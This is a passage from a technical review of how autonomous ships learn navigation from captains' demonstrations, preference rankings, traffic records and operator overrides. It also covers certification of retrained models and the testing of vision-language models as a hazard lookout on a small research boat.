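As k increases, aₖ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so almost nothing of the route is left by the end. A neural network receives the noisy route τₖ, the step k and the situation s, and learns to estimate the noise ε by minimising |ε − ε̂(τₖ, k, s)|². To plan, the software starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until it has a route that suits the situation. Depending on the starting noise, the route may turn early or late.

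Osaka Metropolitan University's *Experienced captains vs. conventional AI* (2026) describes such a planner, trained on manoeuvres of the Fukae-Maru, Kobe University's training ship, in Japan's crowded Seto Inland Sea. The team compared it with two planners based on more conventional imitation learning. In a realistic simulation, it handled situations that the other two had trouble with, involving varying numbers of ships, coastlines and narrow channels. It also complied with the collision regulations in a set of test encounters. The university's announcement gives no figures, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

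The planner also kept to the correct lane in the Akashi Kaikyo Traffic Route, although nobody had programmed it to, presumably because the Fukae-Maru kept to that lane whenever it passed through. A model can therefore learn a local custom that its engineers may never have heard of, and it would learn a bad custom in the same way.

The planner is the latest of several from this group. In *Data-Driven Route Planning for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Higaki, Hashimoto and Yoshioka (2025) compare three approaches, using captains' manoeuvres in a simulator and records from the Fukae-Maru at sea. Inverse reinforcement learning produced rewards consistent with the COLREGs, imitation learning reproduced human-like avoidance, and the diffusion policy generated feasible routes in congested water. The group has also used adversarial imitation, in which one network learns to distinguish the planner's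 routes from the captains' and the planner trains until that network no longer can. According to *Development and evaluation of route planner using imitation learning*, an entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, the resulting routes were safer and more efficient than those of an earlier system, as measured by standard indicators of collision risk.

In the Fukae-Maru work, the demonstrations took place at sea, but the reported tests of the planners have been simulations. The same is true of the Singapore study. The KAKEN grant plan includes trials with model ships and real ships, which would add things that simulators tend to simplify, such as currents, sensor errors and other crews who respond in their own way.

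### Ranking two turns

Navigators can teach a preference without steering, by comparing manoeuvres. Suppose ten of them compare two options for the crossing. Turn A is 30 degrees to starboard at once, which leaves a gap of 1.1 nautical miles. Turn B is the same turn six minutes later, which leaves about 0.66. Seven prefer A and three prefer B.

The Bradley–Terry model converts such choices into rewards. It assumes that

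P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

which is the maximum-entropy formula applied to just two options. Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B gives exp(r_A − r_B). With 7 choices against 3, the reward difference is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. For many pairs of manoeuvres, a program trains a reward model to make the navigators' choices as probable as possible, and the ship can then use that reward in the same way as one written by engineers.

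The difference is 0.85 whatever the reason three navigators disagreed. They may have chosen by mistake or thought the two turns equally good. They may also have noticed a shoal that turn A would cross and turn B would clear, in which case they are right and A is dangerous. Ten navigators who each choose A 70% of the time produce the same figure as seven who always choose A and three who never do. The model treats the disagreement in both cases as noise around a single shared scale.

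A ship that always picks the manoeuvre with the higher reward will choose turn A every time, even if three of the ten navigators did not choose it. Ten is also a small sample. If navigators had no preference, seven or more out of ten would still choose A about 17% of the time. Before training on such a result, developers would do well to ask the three for their reasons, which takes a few minutes and may reveal a missing feature of the situation.

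### What traffic records contain

Asking navigators takes up their time, whereas AIS records are plentiful. *Enhancing collision avoidance in mixed waterborne transport* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025), a study from Delft University of Technology, uses these records to model what the researchers call navigational preferences. These are habits inferred from ships' tracks, without any rankings from navigators.

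In two weeks of traffic near Rotterdam, the researchers found 1,587 pairs of ships that came close enough for a possible conflict. A neural network compressed the data on each encounter, including speeds, turns, bearings and predicted closest approach, into a short code. A clustering program then sorted the codes into four groups, which the researchers describe as cautious and steady, speeding through, adjusting gradually, and reacting sharply to avoid imminent collision.

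Those descriptions are interpretations. In the group described as avoiding imminent collision, the average predicted gap was still about 2.8 nautical miles late in the encounter, which does not look like an emergency. The choice of four groups was also partly a judgement, since one of the team's three measures favoured two.

The groups did seem to help with prediction. The model used five minutes of movement to forecast where both ships would go. Over 20 minutes, it accounted for 85% of the variation in the tracks, compared with 75% for the best of four simpler networks. Over 10 minutes, one of the simpler networks was slightly more accurate. The model's mean squared error was twenty times as large over 20 minutes as over 10, which Song and colleagues attributed to growing uncertainty and accumulated errors.

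They then used the forecast as the route for a simulated tug in one recorded encounter. On that route alone, the predicted gap fell to 21.6 metres. A programmed planner, set to step in when the gap dropped to 50 metres with 20 seconds left, raised it to 24.7 metres. Although the route resembled what people do, it did not keep the tug outside the researchers' own safety limit.

AIS data shows what ships did, but not whether they should have done it. The human crews in the Singapore data spent about 15% of their time in what the researchers count as a near miss. Some of that is probably unavoidable in a crowded strait, but a cloned policy still learns from it. If a ship turned illegally to port and avoided a collision, the record looks like a successful manoeuvre. The track also doesn't show whether the two crews had agreed something by radio.

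Lesy and colleagues explain that behaviour cloning copies poor actions along with good ones because it does not use rewards. They compared it with conservative Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, lowers its estimates for actions missing from the data, and can in principle discard bad examples. In their simulations, both methods learned policies about as good as the data. Conservative Q-learning also needs a reward for every recorded step, so engineers must again choose weights.

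Deleting the near misses also removes some of the few examples of a crew getting out of trouble, including cases in which a stand-on ship had to act because the other did not give way. The model then has even less data on what to do after an error. It would be better to keep the near misses and have experienced navigators mark where each encounter went wrong and where the recovery began.

### "Safe distance" and "ample time"

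Navigators can mark a mistake only if they agree on what counts as one, and the COLREGs leave much of this undefined. Rule 8 requires ships to act in "ample time" and pass at a safe distance, but it gives no figure for either.

In the crossing, a navigator who turns 30 degrees with 12 minutes left passes 0.88 nautical miles from the other ship. One who turns with 6 minutes left passes at 0.44 nautical miles, or about 810 metres. Both stay outside the 555-metre limit that Pham and colleagues took from experts, and either could claim to have turned in ample time. The first might still think the second reckless, and the second might object that turning so early for every ship would make it impossible to hold a course in busy water.

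In *A novel arena-based collision avoidance behavior analysis method for autonomous ships*, He, Liu and colleagues look for the earliest and latest moments at which a manoeuvre is effective, partly to reduce unnecessarily early ones. The latest moment can be calculated because it depends on what the ship can physically do, but how much margin to leave before it is a matter of judgement.

Engineers still have to choose the size of the area to keep clear around a ship, and a size that is reasonable in one setting can be unsuitable in another. *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance* (2024) bases its exclusive area on the ship's length of 340 metres, and the calculated danger rises from 0 at the edge to 1 at the centre. *2-Level Reinforcement Learning for Ships on Inland Waterways* (2023) uses an ellipse scaled to three ship's widths on one axis and one ship's length on the other, because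 vessels on a river have to pass close alongside when they overtake.

Good seamanship is even harder to define. Chalmers, a Swedish technical university, notes in its description of the project *Learning from Algorithm Based decision Support systems (COLREG-LABS)* that decisions on crewed ships depend on the navigator's experience and interpretation of good seamanship. The area, the traffic and the type of ship also affect how people apply the rules. A dataset that mixes ferry captains with tanker captains may therefore contain several standards, each sensible for its own ship, and a model without information about which ship it is steering will learn a compromise between them.

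### Copy the navigators or enforce the rules?

One reason to learn from navigators is that the rules do not determine the manoeuvre and engineers struggle to write a reward that does. Higaki and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both give this reason for their work. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Data-Driven Maritime Navigation* (2025), which uses a hand-written reward, lists inverse reinforcement learning among the more principled ways to balance efficiency, safety and compliance. Another reason is other people's safety. Song and colleagues want autonomous ships to behave as human crews expect, because a lawful but unfamiliar manoeuvre may lead another navigator to misread what the ship is doing.

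Explicit rules are useful because common behaviour can be wrong. Crews cut corners, and software that copies them will do the same, possibly across a whole fleet. Engineers can at least check whether a ship breaks a written rule. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* expresses the COLREGs as a logical formula. During training, a program checks the ships' movements against this formula, and the software loses reward for each violation. A cloned policy has no such formula. The distance it treats as safe depends on thousands of internal numbers, and an assessor can discover it only by testing the policy in many encounters.

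Supporters of demonstrations can reply that the formula also needs thresholds. Its definition of an early turn or a safe gap enforces one engineer's reading of the rules, and that engineer may have less experience at sea than the people in the data. The formula may also penalise a justified departure from the rules under Rule 2, which a good captain would make without hesitation. This is a fair objection to treating the formula as the law itself, but the thresholds are written down, so a surveyor who thinks 50 metres is too little can say so before the ship sails.

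The present evidence favours using explicit rules and demonstrations for different parts of the decision. Rules can exclude an unlawful turn to port in the crossing and set a minimum gap, and demonstrations can guide the timing and size of the turn within those limits. The Delft simulation combined a learned route with a programmed check in roughly this way. With 20 seconds left, the check gained the tug about 3 metres. To be of much use, a check has to rule out a bad route while the ship still has time to take a different one.

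## How does a human override become a lesson for the system?

Navigators can also teach the software while it steers. When an operator cancels the software's port turn across a cargo ship's bow and steers to starboard, the override provides a demonstration of what to do and a comparison between the two turns, since the operator evidently thought starboard was better. But the operator was trying to avoid a collision and had no time to explain, so someone else has to work out later why the operator intervened.

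### From the override to the next version

For each decision, the ship's log needs to record the situation as the software represented it, the action the software proposed, the action the ship took and whether a person had taken control. A reviewer ashore finds the override, replays the sensor recordings and looks for the cause. Several faults could produce the same port turn, and each needs a different correction.

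| Cause of the port turn | What the recordings show | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The detector missed the cargo ship | The ship is visible on camera but missing from the software's list of objects | Label the images and retrain the detector |
| The tracker gave the cargo ship the wrong course | Its track disagrees with the radar | Correct the tracking program |
| The penalty for breaking the COLREGs was too small | The tracks were right, but the port turn had the better score | Change the penalty |
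| A learned policy chose badly | The tracks were right, and the policy proposed port | Retrain the policy on the correction |
| The port turn was justified | A shoal that the operator overlooked lay to starboard | Leave the model alone and improve the operator's display or training |

Retraining the wrong part of the system after an override can make it worse. If the detector missed a cargo ship and the operator turned to starboard to avoid it, the log contains the turn but not the ship. A policy trained on the operator's action then learns to turn to starboard in an empty sea.

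After retraining the right part, engineers rerun the encounter with variations, such as a faster cargo ship. They also rerun the old scenarios, because the internal numbers they changed to produce the starboard turn affect the ship's behaviour in other encounters too. If the new version passes, they release it to the ships.

*Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (Murray, Rødseth and colleagues, 2022) lists several difficulties with retraining a model. Developers have to detect when retraining is needed, trace why the model's performance changed afterwards and decide whether the new version should replace the old one. Repeated experiments can also fit a model too closely to the data used to check it, so engineers need to hold some scenarios back until the end.

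### Labelling the situations that the learner reaches

A cloned policy's small errors take the ship away from the tracks in its training data. Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, tackles this by having an expert label the situations that the learner itself reaches. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the cycle:

1. Engineers train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
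2. The policy steers, and the program records the situations that result.
3. The expert gives the action that would have been right in each of them.
4. Engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain the policy and return to step 2.

Suppose the policy turns 24 degrees in a crossing where a navigator would have turned 30. The ship is then on a course that no demonstration contains, and the navigator labels that situation "6 degrees more to starboard". The training data for the next version of the policy then includes an example of how to correct that error.

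The expert and the learner can also share control while the program collects data. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the policy for round i as

πᵢ = βᵢ πᴱ + (1 − βᵢ) πᵢᴸ

where πᴱ is the expert's policy and πᵢᴸ the learner's. At each step, the expert has control with probability βᵢ. Engineers can start with βᵢ near 1 and lower it as the learner improves.

The advantage of dataset aggregation over behaviour cloning grows with the length of the task. According to *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), the number of demonstrations behaviour cloning needs to match an expert rises with the square of the task's length, while the number of labels dataset aggregation needs rises in proportion to the length. For a passage twice as long, cloning may need four times as many examples and dataset aggregation only twice as many.

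*JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) simulates traffic in the Singapore Strait, where a passage can last over an hour, or more than 360 decisions at one every ten seconds. The learned policies could reach most destinations but collided in 20–45% of runs. Adding a safety layer that forecasts nearby ships' movements over a short period and adjusts the policy's action cut collisions to 1–3% of runs, without human corrections. Developers should probably try such a layer before asking navigators to label thousands of situations.

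Labelling every situation is tedious for an expert, and most labels would only tell the system to continue what it is doing. The labels can also be poor. Spencer and colleagues point out that experts who suggest actions without controlling the vehicle don't feel the effect of their suggestions, so they respond late and then overcorrect. In addition, letting a partly trained policy steer into dangerous situations is acceptable only in a simulator. With overrides, the person takes control only when necessary, and the simplest methods train only on the actions the person takes while in control.

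### An override as a preference

Those methods make no use of the action that the person rejected. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deployable Vision-driven UAV River Navigation via Human-in-the-loop Preference Alignment*, treat each override as a preference for the human's action, aʰ, over the software's, aᵃ, in the same situation s. Training minimises

−ln [ π(aʰ | s) / (π(aʰ | s) + π(aᵃ | s)) ]

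which is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability, with the logarithms of the policy's own probabilities in place of rewards. If the policy gives the port turn a probability of 0.6 and the starboard turn 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. If retraining swaps the two probabilities, it falls to 0.29.

This correction mainly changes how the policy behaves in the situation where the override happened, so the researchers also train a reward model on the same preferences and use it to adjust the policy at steps where nobody intervened. They limit how far each update can move the policy so that a few overrides don't change all of it at once.

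The method was tested on a drone that follows rivers by camera. In simulation, a person supervised five flights by a partly trained policy and overrode it only when it was about to do something unsafe or was clearly making no progress. Of the 846 steps in these flights, 144 (17%) were overrides, though the share ranged from 5% to 53% between flights. After training on these flights, the combined method had the highest average reward of the seven methods compared, and its results varied least between starting positions. However, the final test used the same five starting positions as the training flights, so it shows little about how well the method would work on unfamiliar stretches of river.

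The team then flew a real drone along about 1.7 kilometres of the Wabash River in Indiana, in five flights totalling 377 steps. The software retrained on the latest overrides every ten steps. Overrides became rarer, and on the last flight the drone passed a highway crossing without help, despite an image-processing fault like the one that had stalled it on the first flight. Wang and colleagues report no comparison flights with an unchanged policy, so some of the decline may be due to easier water or to the supervisor growing used to the drone.

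### Seven minutes of supervision

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot from scratch. A person watched each robot and took over with a joystick when it went wrong. Training took 2,000 steps at five decisions a second, or about seven minutes of supervision.

The program learns a value Q for each action in each situation. When a person overrides an action, the program pushes Q towards +1 for the person's action and towards −1 for the overridden one. At every step, with or without an override, it also pushes Q(s, a) towards γ max Q(s′, a′), the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. The policy then learns to choose actions with high values while staying close to what the person did.

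The researchers compared this with behaviour cloning on the same amount of human demonstration. Each figure below is the success rate over 20 trials in a corridor.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | Learning from interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Move straight ahead | 25% | 100% |
| Avoid fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoid a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stop for someone who suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |

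In a separate test, the four-legged robot had to follow a person who turned sharply, which nobody had done during training. It succeeded in all 20 trials, while the cloned policy failed in all 20. The difference is large, but 20 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. That rate may be tolerable for a small robot in a corridor, but it is hardly acceptable for a ship.

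Spencer and colleagues used a one-tenth-scale car to show a weakness of learning only from a person's rescues. When they trained it only on the actions the expert took after stepping in, it needed 223 of them to learn to get round a corner without crashing. But it wove from side to side, because most of its examples showed a driver getting out of trouble. Their own method also learned from the periods when the expert left the car alone. It needed 311 expert actions and more driving overall, but the steering was much smoother. A ship trained only on rescues might likewise learn to escape danger late without learning to avoid it.

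### Eight seconds of apparent approval

Learning from periods without an override requires deciding why the operator did not intervene. The operator may have approved of the action, been looking at another ship, or had doubts and waited to see whether the software would correct itself. An on-call operator who received no alarm was not judging the action at all. Peng and colleagues treat every action the person let pass as acceptable, which is reasonable when somebody is standing beside the robot with a joystick. A ship's log would have to record at least whether the operator had that ship on screen.

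Even attentive operators react late. Suppose the software starts the port turn and the operator overrides it 8 seconds later. A log with one entry per second would contain eight entries in which the ship turned towards danger and nobody objected, or 40 if it recorded five decisions a second. The operator may not have been careless, since at 12 knots the ship covers only about 50 metres in 8 seconds and its heading may hardly have changed.

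The harm these entries do depends on the training method. One method that Wang and colleagues tested for comparison scores an overridden action −1 and an unopposed action +0.1. Eight unopposed seconds of the port turn would add up to +0.8 and nearly cancel the −1 from the override. A method that trains only on the person's actions ignores those eight seconds, so the system doesn't learn that its actions during them were wrong either.

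Spencer and colleagues mark the last 15 steps before an override as bad, about 3 metres of driving, because the car's planner looks that far ahead. On the ship, a 15-second window would mark all eight bad entries as bad, but also seven from before the error began. A 5-second window would leave three bad entries marked as good. A fixed window can't suit every override, so for serious cases a reviewer should find the start of the error in the recording.

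An override is hardest to turn into a lesson when the error is a failure to act. Suppose a navigator would have turned with 12 minutes left, but the software holds its course until the operator steps in with 6 minutes left. In the log, the operator appears to approve of the course for those six minutes. Since the COLREGs don't define "ample time", two reviewers could reasonably disagree by several minutes about when the error began.

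A late override also changes what a model can learn from the operator's own action. The operator now has to turn about 62 degrees to pass the cargo ship at the same distance that a 30-degree turn would have given with 12 minutes left (ignoring the time the turn takes). The larger turn may be the right response to a late start, but a model could wrongly apply it to encounters with plenty of time left.

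Some overrides correct an action that was safe but unfamiliar. Peng and colleagues ran simulated driving tests in which a trained program played the supervisor. It took over whenever the learner chose an action that the supervisor had less than a 5% chance of choosing, whether or not the action was dangerous. A human operator who intervenes like this trains the ship's software to copy the operator's habits. To check whether an override was needed for safety, a reviewer can replay the encounter in a simulator and let the software finish its manoeuvre. The result is only an estimate, because the other ship's crew may have been responding to the override.

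Different operators will also step in at different points. The expert who supervised Spencer and colleagues' small car had trained to intervene consistently. In a separate racing simulation, the supervising program rated similar situations very differently, and the system learning from its interventions improved quickly at first and then stalled. *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm* (2025), which used human feedback to adjust the behaviour of a group of uncrewed boats, also lists inconsistent feedback as a limitation. A remote operations centre with several shifts of operators is likely to have the same problem.

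### From robots to ships

No published study seems to have retrained a large ship's navigation software on overrides. Research on vessels has mostly used other kinds of human input, such as the expert demonstrations in *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel*.

The nearest experiment at full scale involved a small survey craft on a Californian reservoir. Somers and Hollinger, in *Coactive Learning with a Human Expert for Robotic Information Gathering*, had the software propose a route and an expert improve it by moving a waypoint. The program describes each route by features **φ**, such as the depth and temperature of the water along it, and updates their weights after each correction:

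**w**ₜ₊₁ = **w**ₜ + λ[**φ**(improved route) − **φ**(proposed route)]

If the expert moves the route into deeper water, the program raises the weight for depth. One careless correction could distort the weights, so the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the estimates so far and used its centre. The program learned an expert's preferences in 10 to 15 corrections. In one trial on the reservoir, the ratio between the two features was 1.56 along the program's route and 1.50 along a human-planned route.

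The expert made these corrections during planning, with no other ship approaching. Discounting unusual corrections also suits survey routes better than collision avoidance, where a single unusual override may be the most important one.

The robot results are hard to apply to large ships, mainly because large ships respond slowly. When a person stops a delivery robot, both the person and the robot can detect at once whether it helped. At sea, the effect of a turn may take minutes to appear, and by then the operator may have given several more orders. The other ship's crew will have reacted too, so it is hard to attribute the outcome to any one action.

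Useful examples also accumulate slowly. Peng and colleagues' 2,000 steps would take more than five and a half hours at one decision every ten seconds, and a ship in open water would hold its course on most of them.

Rare overrides also create a weighting problem. One method in the drone study multiplies the weight of each override by the ratio of ordinary steps to overrides, which was about 5 across the five simulated flights. A ship that makes a decision every ten seconds makes 8,640 a day. If the operator overrode only one of them, the same formula would give that override as much weight as all the day's other decisions combined, even if the operator was mistaken.

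Learning explicit rules might make better use of a few examples. *COLREG-Compliant Machine Learning for Safe and Legal Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (Treloar, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) presents early work from the University of Bath on a framework that lets a vessel consult the COLREGs and learn from human oversight. The framework uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that fits the examples people provide. The program learned Rule 13, on overtaking, from bearings sorted into categories. The researchers also explored an exception to Rule 15, on crossing, using examples inspired by court cases.

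A surveyor can read a rule learned in this way and reject it, but the rule can be no more precise than the categories it uses. A ship is overtaking when it approaches from more than 112.5 degrees off the bow of the ship ahead. If the categories are 10 degrees wide, the one from 110 to 120 covers both sides of that limit, and no rule using these categories can separate them. The work is preliminary, and the reported demonstrations used bearing data and legal examples. How well the method handles late or mistaken overrides is not yet known.

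### Learning at sea or ashore

A surveyor approves a ship's system before it enters service by checking that it can handle the situations it will meet. If the ship then retrained itself after every override, after a few weeks it would be running software that nobody had approved. Murray and colleagues conclude that learning during operation is not currently realistic for vehicles that need safety certification, though they acknowledge that some authors consider it essential to full autonomy.

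The drone study illustrates their concern, because retraining every ten steps could have produced as many as 37 versions of the policy in 377 steps, with no time to test any of them separately. Retraining can also make a policy worse, and Wang and colleagues note that this occasionally happened in simulation even with their best method.

The usual reply is to freeze the model at sea. Each ship runs a fixed, approved version and only records its overrides. Engineers ashore combine the logs from the whole fleet, retrain the model, test it and submit it for approval before any ship installs it. Murray and colleagues' objection leaves room for this, since they accept machine learning in detection and planning if developers can verify that it works for its intended use. (What those tests should contain is a separate question.)

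Freezing the model keeps a known fault in service until the next release. If 20 sister ships share the port-turn error and approval takes three months, all 20 could repeat it in that time. Until then, the fleet operator can require continuous supervision in crossings or add a programmed rule that blocks the turn. Either change is easier to check than a retrained network. Because a ship can kill people, knowing which software is on board seems worth the delay.

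A frozen model can still get worse, for example as cameras age or new kinds of vessel appear that were not in the training data. A rise in overrides may be the first sign that the model needs retraining. A fall is harder to interpret, because operators also override less when they stop watching closely.

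## Can a ship recognise a hazard that its training labels left out?

Engineers can add a hazard to the training data only after somebody has thought of it or a ship has met it, so some hazards will always be missing. A ship that meets one of these is in an out-of-distribution situation, which is one unlike the examples its software learned from.

An object detector discards every detection whose confidence falls below a threshold. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains that when an object is outside the detector's class list, the detector may confidently mislabel it as a familiar class or ignore it. For example, it could label a drifting container "boat" or treat it as open water.

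A detector can classify an object correctly and still miss what makes it dangerous. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of work on road vehicles, distinguishes objects of an unknown category from unusual examples of a known one. At sea, a burning ferry is an unusual example of a known category. The label "ferry" is correct, but a ship that treats it like any other ferry may pass too close.

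### Four hazards that depend on meaning

A blue and white flag on a buoy can mean that divers are below. The software may detect the buoy and steer around it but still pass over the place where a diver is about to surface. A person in the water also differs from a small obstacle because the ship may have to stop, keep clear or stay close enough to help. Water beside a burning dock or behind an improvised "keep out" sign looks as navigable as it did before.

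Engineers could add diver flags to the class list and write a rule for them, but they cannot do this for everything someone might paint on a board. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, may correctly interpret a diver flag without any labels from ships, because it was trained on huge numbers of images and documents from the internet.

Christensen and colleagues built a system called Semantic Lookout to try this on milliAmpere1, a 5-metre research boat. The system covers the interval between an alert and a remote operator taking control, during which the draft MASS Code required a ship to enter a predefined fallback state. Stopping during that interval isn't always possible and sometimes adds to the danger.

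### The alert, the paths and the joystick

A fast alert compares the current camera image with ordinary ones. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, summarises the image in one sentence about whatever matters for navigation. Another program turns the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. If **e** is the embedding of the new sentence and **e**ᵢ are those of 1,000 ordinary images, the anomaly score is

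s = 1 − max [ **e** · **e**ᵢ / (|**e**| |**e**ᵢ|) ]

The score is close to 0 if the new scene resembles at least one ordinary scene. To set the threshold, the team scored each ordinary image against the other 999 and chose 0.2375, so that about 95% of the scores fell below it.

In a small test, the alert flagged all ten images into which the team had edited hazards such as a burning dock, ice sheets and floating containers. With only ten images, the true miss rate could still be up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The alert also flagged about 4% of 100 ordinary images, and these false alarms may be the bigger practical problem. The program checks an image every one or two seconds, so a 4% rate would mean 72 to 144 flagged images an hour, although many would belong to the same alarm because consecutive images are alike. The alert also cannot react to anything that GPT-4o's summary of the image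 leaves out. If GPT-4o describes a diver flag as a buoy, the summary will resemble those of ordinary scenes and the alert may miss the hazard.

After an alert, a separate program maps the water in the forward camera image and draws straight paths ahead of the boat. It rejects any path that leaves the water or comes within 40 pixels of anything other than water, then keeps up to 15 that are well spread out and numbers them on the image. Option 0 is to hold position. Forty pixels represents a wider gap far from the boat than near the bow, so a production system would need sensors that measure range.

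The vision-language model receives the numbered image and returns the number of one option. It also states what the image shows, why that matters and what to do, in at most 15 words each. It is instructed to prefer option 0, which holds position, when uncertain. The boat also holds position if the answer is late or unusable, or if no path passed the checks. Otherwise it follows the chosen path at 1 knot, without changing the choice on the way, until the operator takes over or the alert clears.

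Checking the paths first limits the harm a mistaken model can do, because the model cannot select a path into a quay that the program has recognised. But the check covers only water and obstacles, so a path through the middle of a diving area can still pass.

When the operator takes over with the joystick, the thrust is

(1 − α) × software command + (0.5 + 0.5α) × joystick command

where α rises from 0 to 1 over a set period. The joystick has an effect immediately, but full control takes slightly longer. If the software orders full thrust ahead and the operator pulls fully astern, the formula at first gives half thrust ahead. The thrust reverses only when α passes one third. That probably matters little at 1 knot, but a faster vessel would need a very short transition.

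### What people thought the boat should do

To test the choices, the researchers collected 40 harbour scenes, ten for each type of hazard. The diver flags and people in the water were real. An image generator added the fires and signs to photographs taken from the boat.

At least 11 people rated each scene. They saw the same numbered options as the model, marked all those they found acceptable and picked one as best. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of the raters accepted it (7 out of 11). To count as a best option, it also needed "best" votes from at least a quarter of the raters, and at least half as many as the leading option. Up to three options could count as best.

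Suppose that, of 11 raters, 5 vote for path 4 as the best option, 4 for holding position and 2 for path 9. Both vote requirements come to at least 3 votes here, so path 4 and holding position are both best options, provided at least 7 raters accepted each of them.

The researchers allowed several answers because a single image was not enough to determine which was right. If an image shows a person in the water, one sensible rater might choose to stop the boat to avoid hitting them, and another might choose to steer away. The image doesn't show which way the person is drifting or what is behind the boat, and the raters may also weigh the risks differently.

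These labels therefore measure agreement with people, which is only a stand-in for safety. If most raters overlooked a small flag, a model that also overlooked it could score well. The paper calls the raters "human raters" and does not describe any experience at sea. When a rater found none of the options acceptable, the researchers recorded a vote for holding position, which may have overstated the raters' support for that option.

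### Describing the scene

The researchers tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran some of them with different amounts of reasoning before the answer, which made 21 versions in all. Each version described every scene three times. The awareness score for a description is

0.50 × hazard + 0.25 × implication + 0.25 × action

where each part runs from 0 to 1. The parts measure whether the description names the hazard, explains why it matters and proposes a sensible response.

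GPT-5 scored highest, with 0.87 ± 0.06 (a 95% interval), and took 30 seconds at its medium reasoning setting. At the high setting it took 59 seconds and did no better. GPT-4.1 scored nearly as high, with 0.83 ± 0.06, in under 6 seconds.

Scores varied widely between hazards, which the averages don't show. At the high setting, GPT-5 scored 0.98 on signs, 0.96 on fires and 0.91 on people in the water, but only 0.62 on diver flags. Across all the models, the lowest-scoring quarter of descriptions included 64% of those for diver flags, 30% for people in the water, 12% for signs and 1% for fires. Models often mistook the flag for an ordinary buoy, or a distant swimmer for a marker or clutter.

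Christensen and colleagues suggest that the flag may be rare in the models' training data. They had also mounted theirs on a blue buoy, which is unusual. *MarineEval* (2025) gives some support to the idea that specialist knowledge is a weak point. It tested 17 vision-language models on 2,000 image-based questions requiring marine expertise, and they did poorly, though none of the questions involved controlling a ship.

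The fires and signs may also have been easy to recognise because they were artificial. In *LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection using a Heterogeneous UAV-USV* (2026), a small model called Florence-2 scored up to 75% on simulated port scenes and below 55% in real conditions. Christensen and colleagues think the size and rarity of the cues mattered more. Their data can't separate the two explanations, because all the conspicuous hazards were edited and all the subtle ones were real.

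Another reason for caution is that GPT-5 graded the descriptions, including its own. It compared each one with a short answer written by people, without seeing the image or knowing which company's model wrote the description. It could still have favoured phrasing like its own. The researchers report no comparison with human grades, so small differences between models mean little.

The grading also rewards vague answers. A description such as "marker ahead, possible danger, keep clear" would earn roughly half marks for each part, or about 0.5 overall, without mentioning divers. GPT-4.1 scored 0.53 on diver flags, and its scores varied very little from scene to scene, so it may have given the same general warning every time.

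### Choosing a path

Each version chose a path three times, and the researchers used the majority choice, defaulting to holding position if all three differed. They compared the models with simple rules that ignore the meaning of the scene, such as always holding position or always taking the path furthest to starboard. GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting did best.

| | GPT-5 (low) | Hold position | Keep to starboard |
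|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable option, all 40 scenes (95% interval) | 68% (52–80%) | 45% (31–60%) | 50% (35–65%) |
| Best option, all 40 scenes (95% interval) | 48% (33–63%) | 38% (24–53%) | 13% (5–26%) |
| Acceptable: fires | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Acceptable: signs | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Acceptable: diver flags | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Acceptable: people in the water | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

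GPT-5 clearly beat keeping to starboard at finding a best option. The other intervals overlap, but there could still be a real difference, because both methods faced the same scenes and can be compared by how often one succeeded where the other failed. The results for each hazard imply at least 10 scenes in which only GPT-5 chose an acceptable option and at least 3 in which only the starboard rule did. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 9% of the time, so GPT-5's lead in acceptable options over a rule that ignores the picture could be luck. Any further scenes on which they disagreed would weaken the evidence for a difference.

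The comparison probably also overstates GPT-5's performance, because it uses the best of 21 versions, selected by their results on the same 40 scenes. GPT-5 chose an acceptable option in 68% of scenes at the low reasoning setting, 58% at medium and 55% at high. Changing the prompt to encourage movement lowered the result at the low setting to 59%. Differences of this size between versions are hard to distinguish from chance.

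In scenes with diver flags or people in the water, the starboard rule chose an acceptable option more often than any model did. But it almost never chose a best option in those scenes, and it would do badly wherever the hazard lay to starboard.

### Why a good description can lead to a poor choice

GPT-4.1 described the scenes well, with an awareness score of 0.83, while GPT-5 nano at its minimal setting scored only 0.36. Yet both models' choices scored exactly the same as holding position for all four hazards, so GPT-4.1's better descriptions made no difference to what the boat would have done. Both models probably chose option 0 nearly every time, as the instructions encouraged them to do when uncertain.

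GPT-5 at the medium setting scored 0.97 for its descriptions of fires but chose an acceptable option in only 4 of the 10 fire scenes. Holding position in every scene would have been acceptable in 6.

"Keep well clear of the fire" is good advice in any fire scene, so a model can give it without knowing exactly where the fire is. To pick a path, the model has to locate the fire, estimate distances from a flat image, match each numbered line to the water it crosses and work out where the boat will end up. It also has to choose one of up to 16 options, whereas many different sentences can earn full marks for a description.

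Sometimes the safest option was not among the choices. All the paths were straight and led forward, so a boat facing a fire could not back away from it. Even a model that understood the scene perfectly would have had to go forward or stay put.

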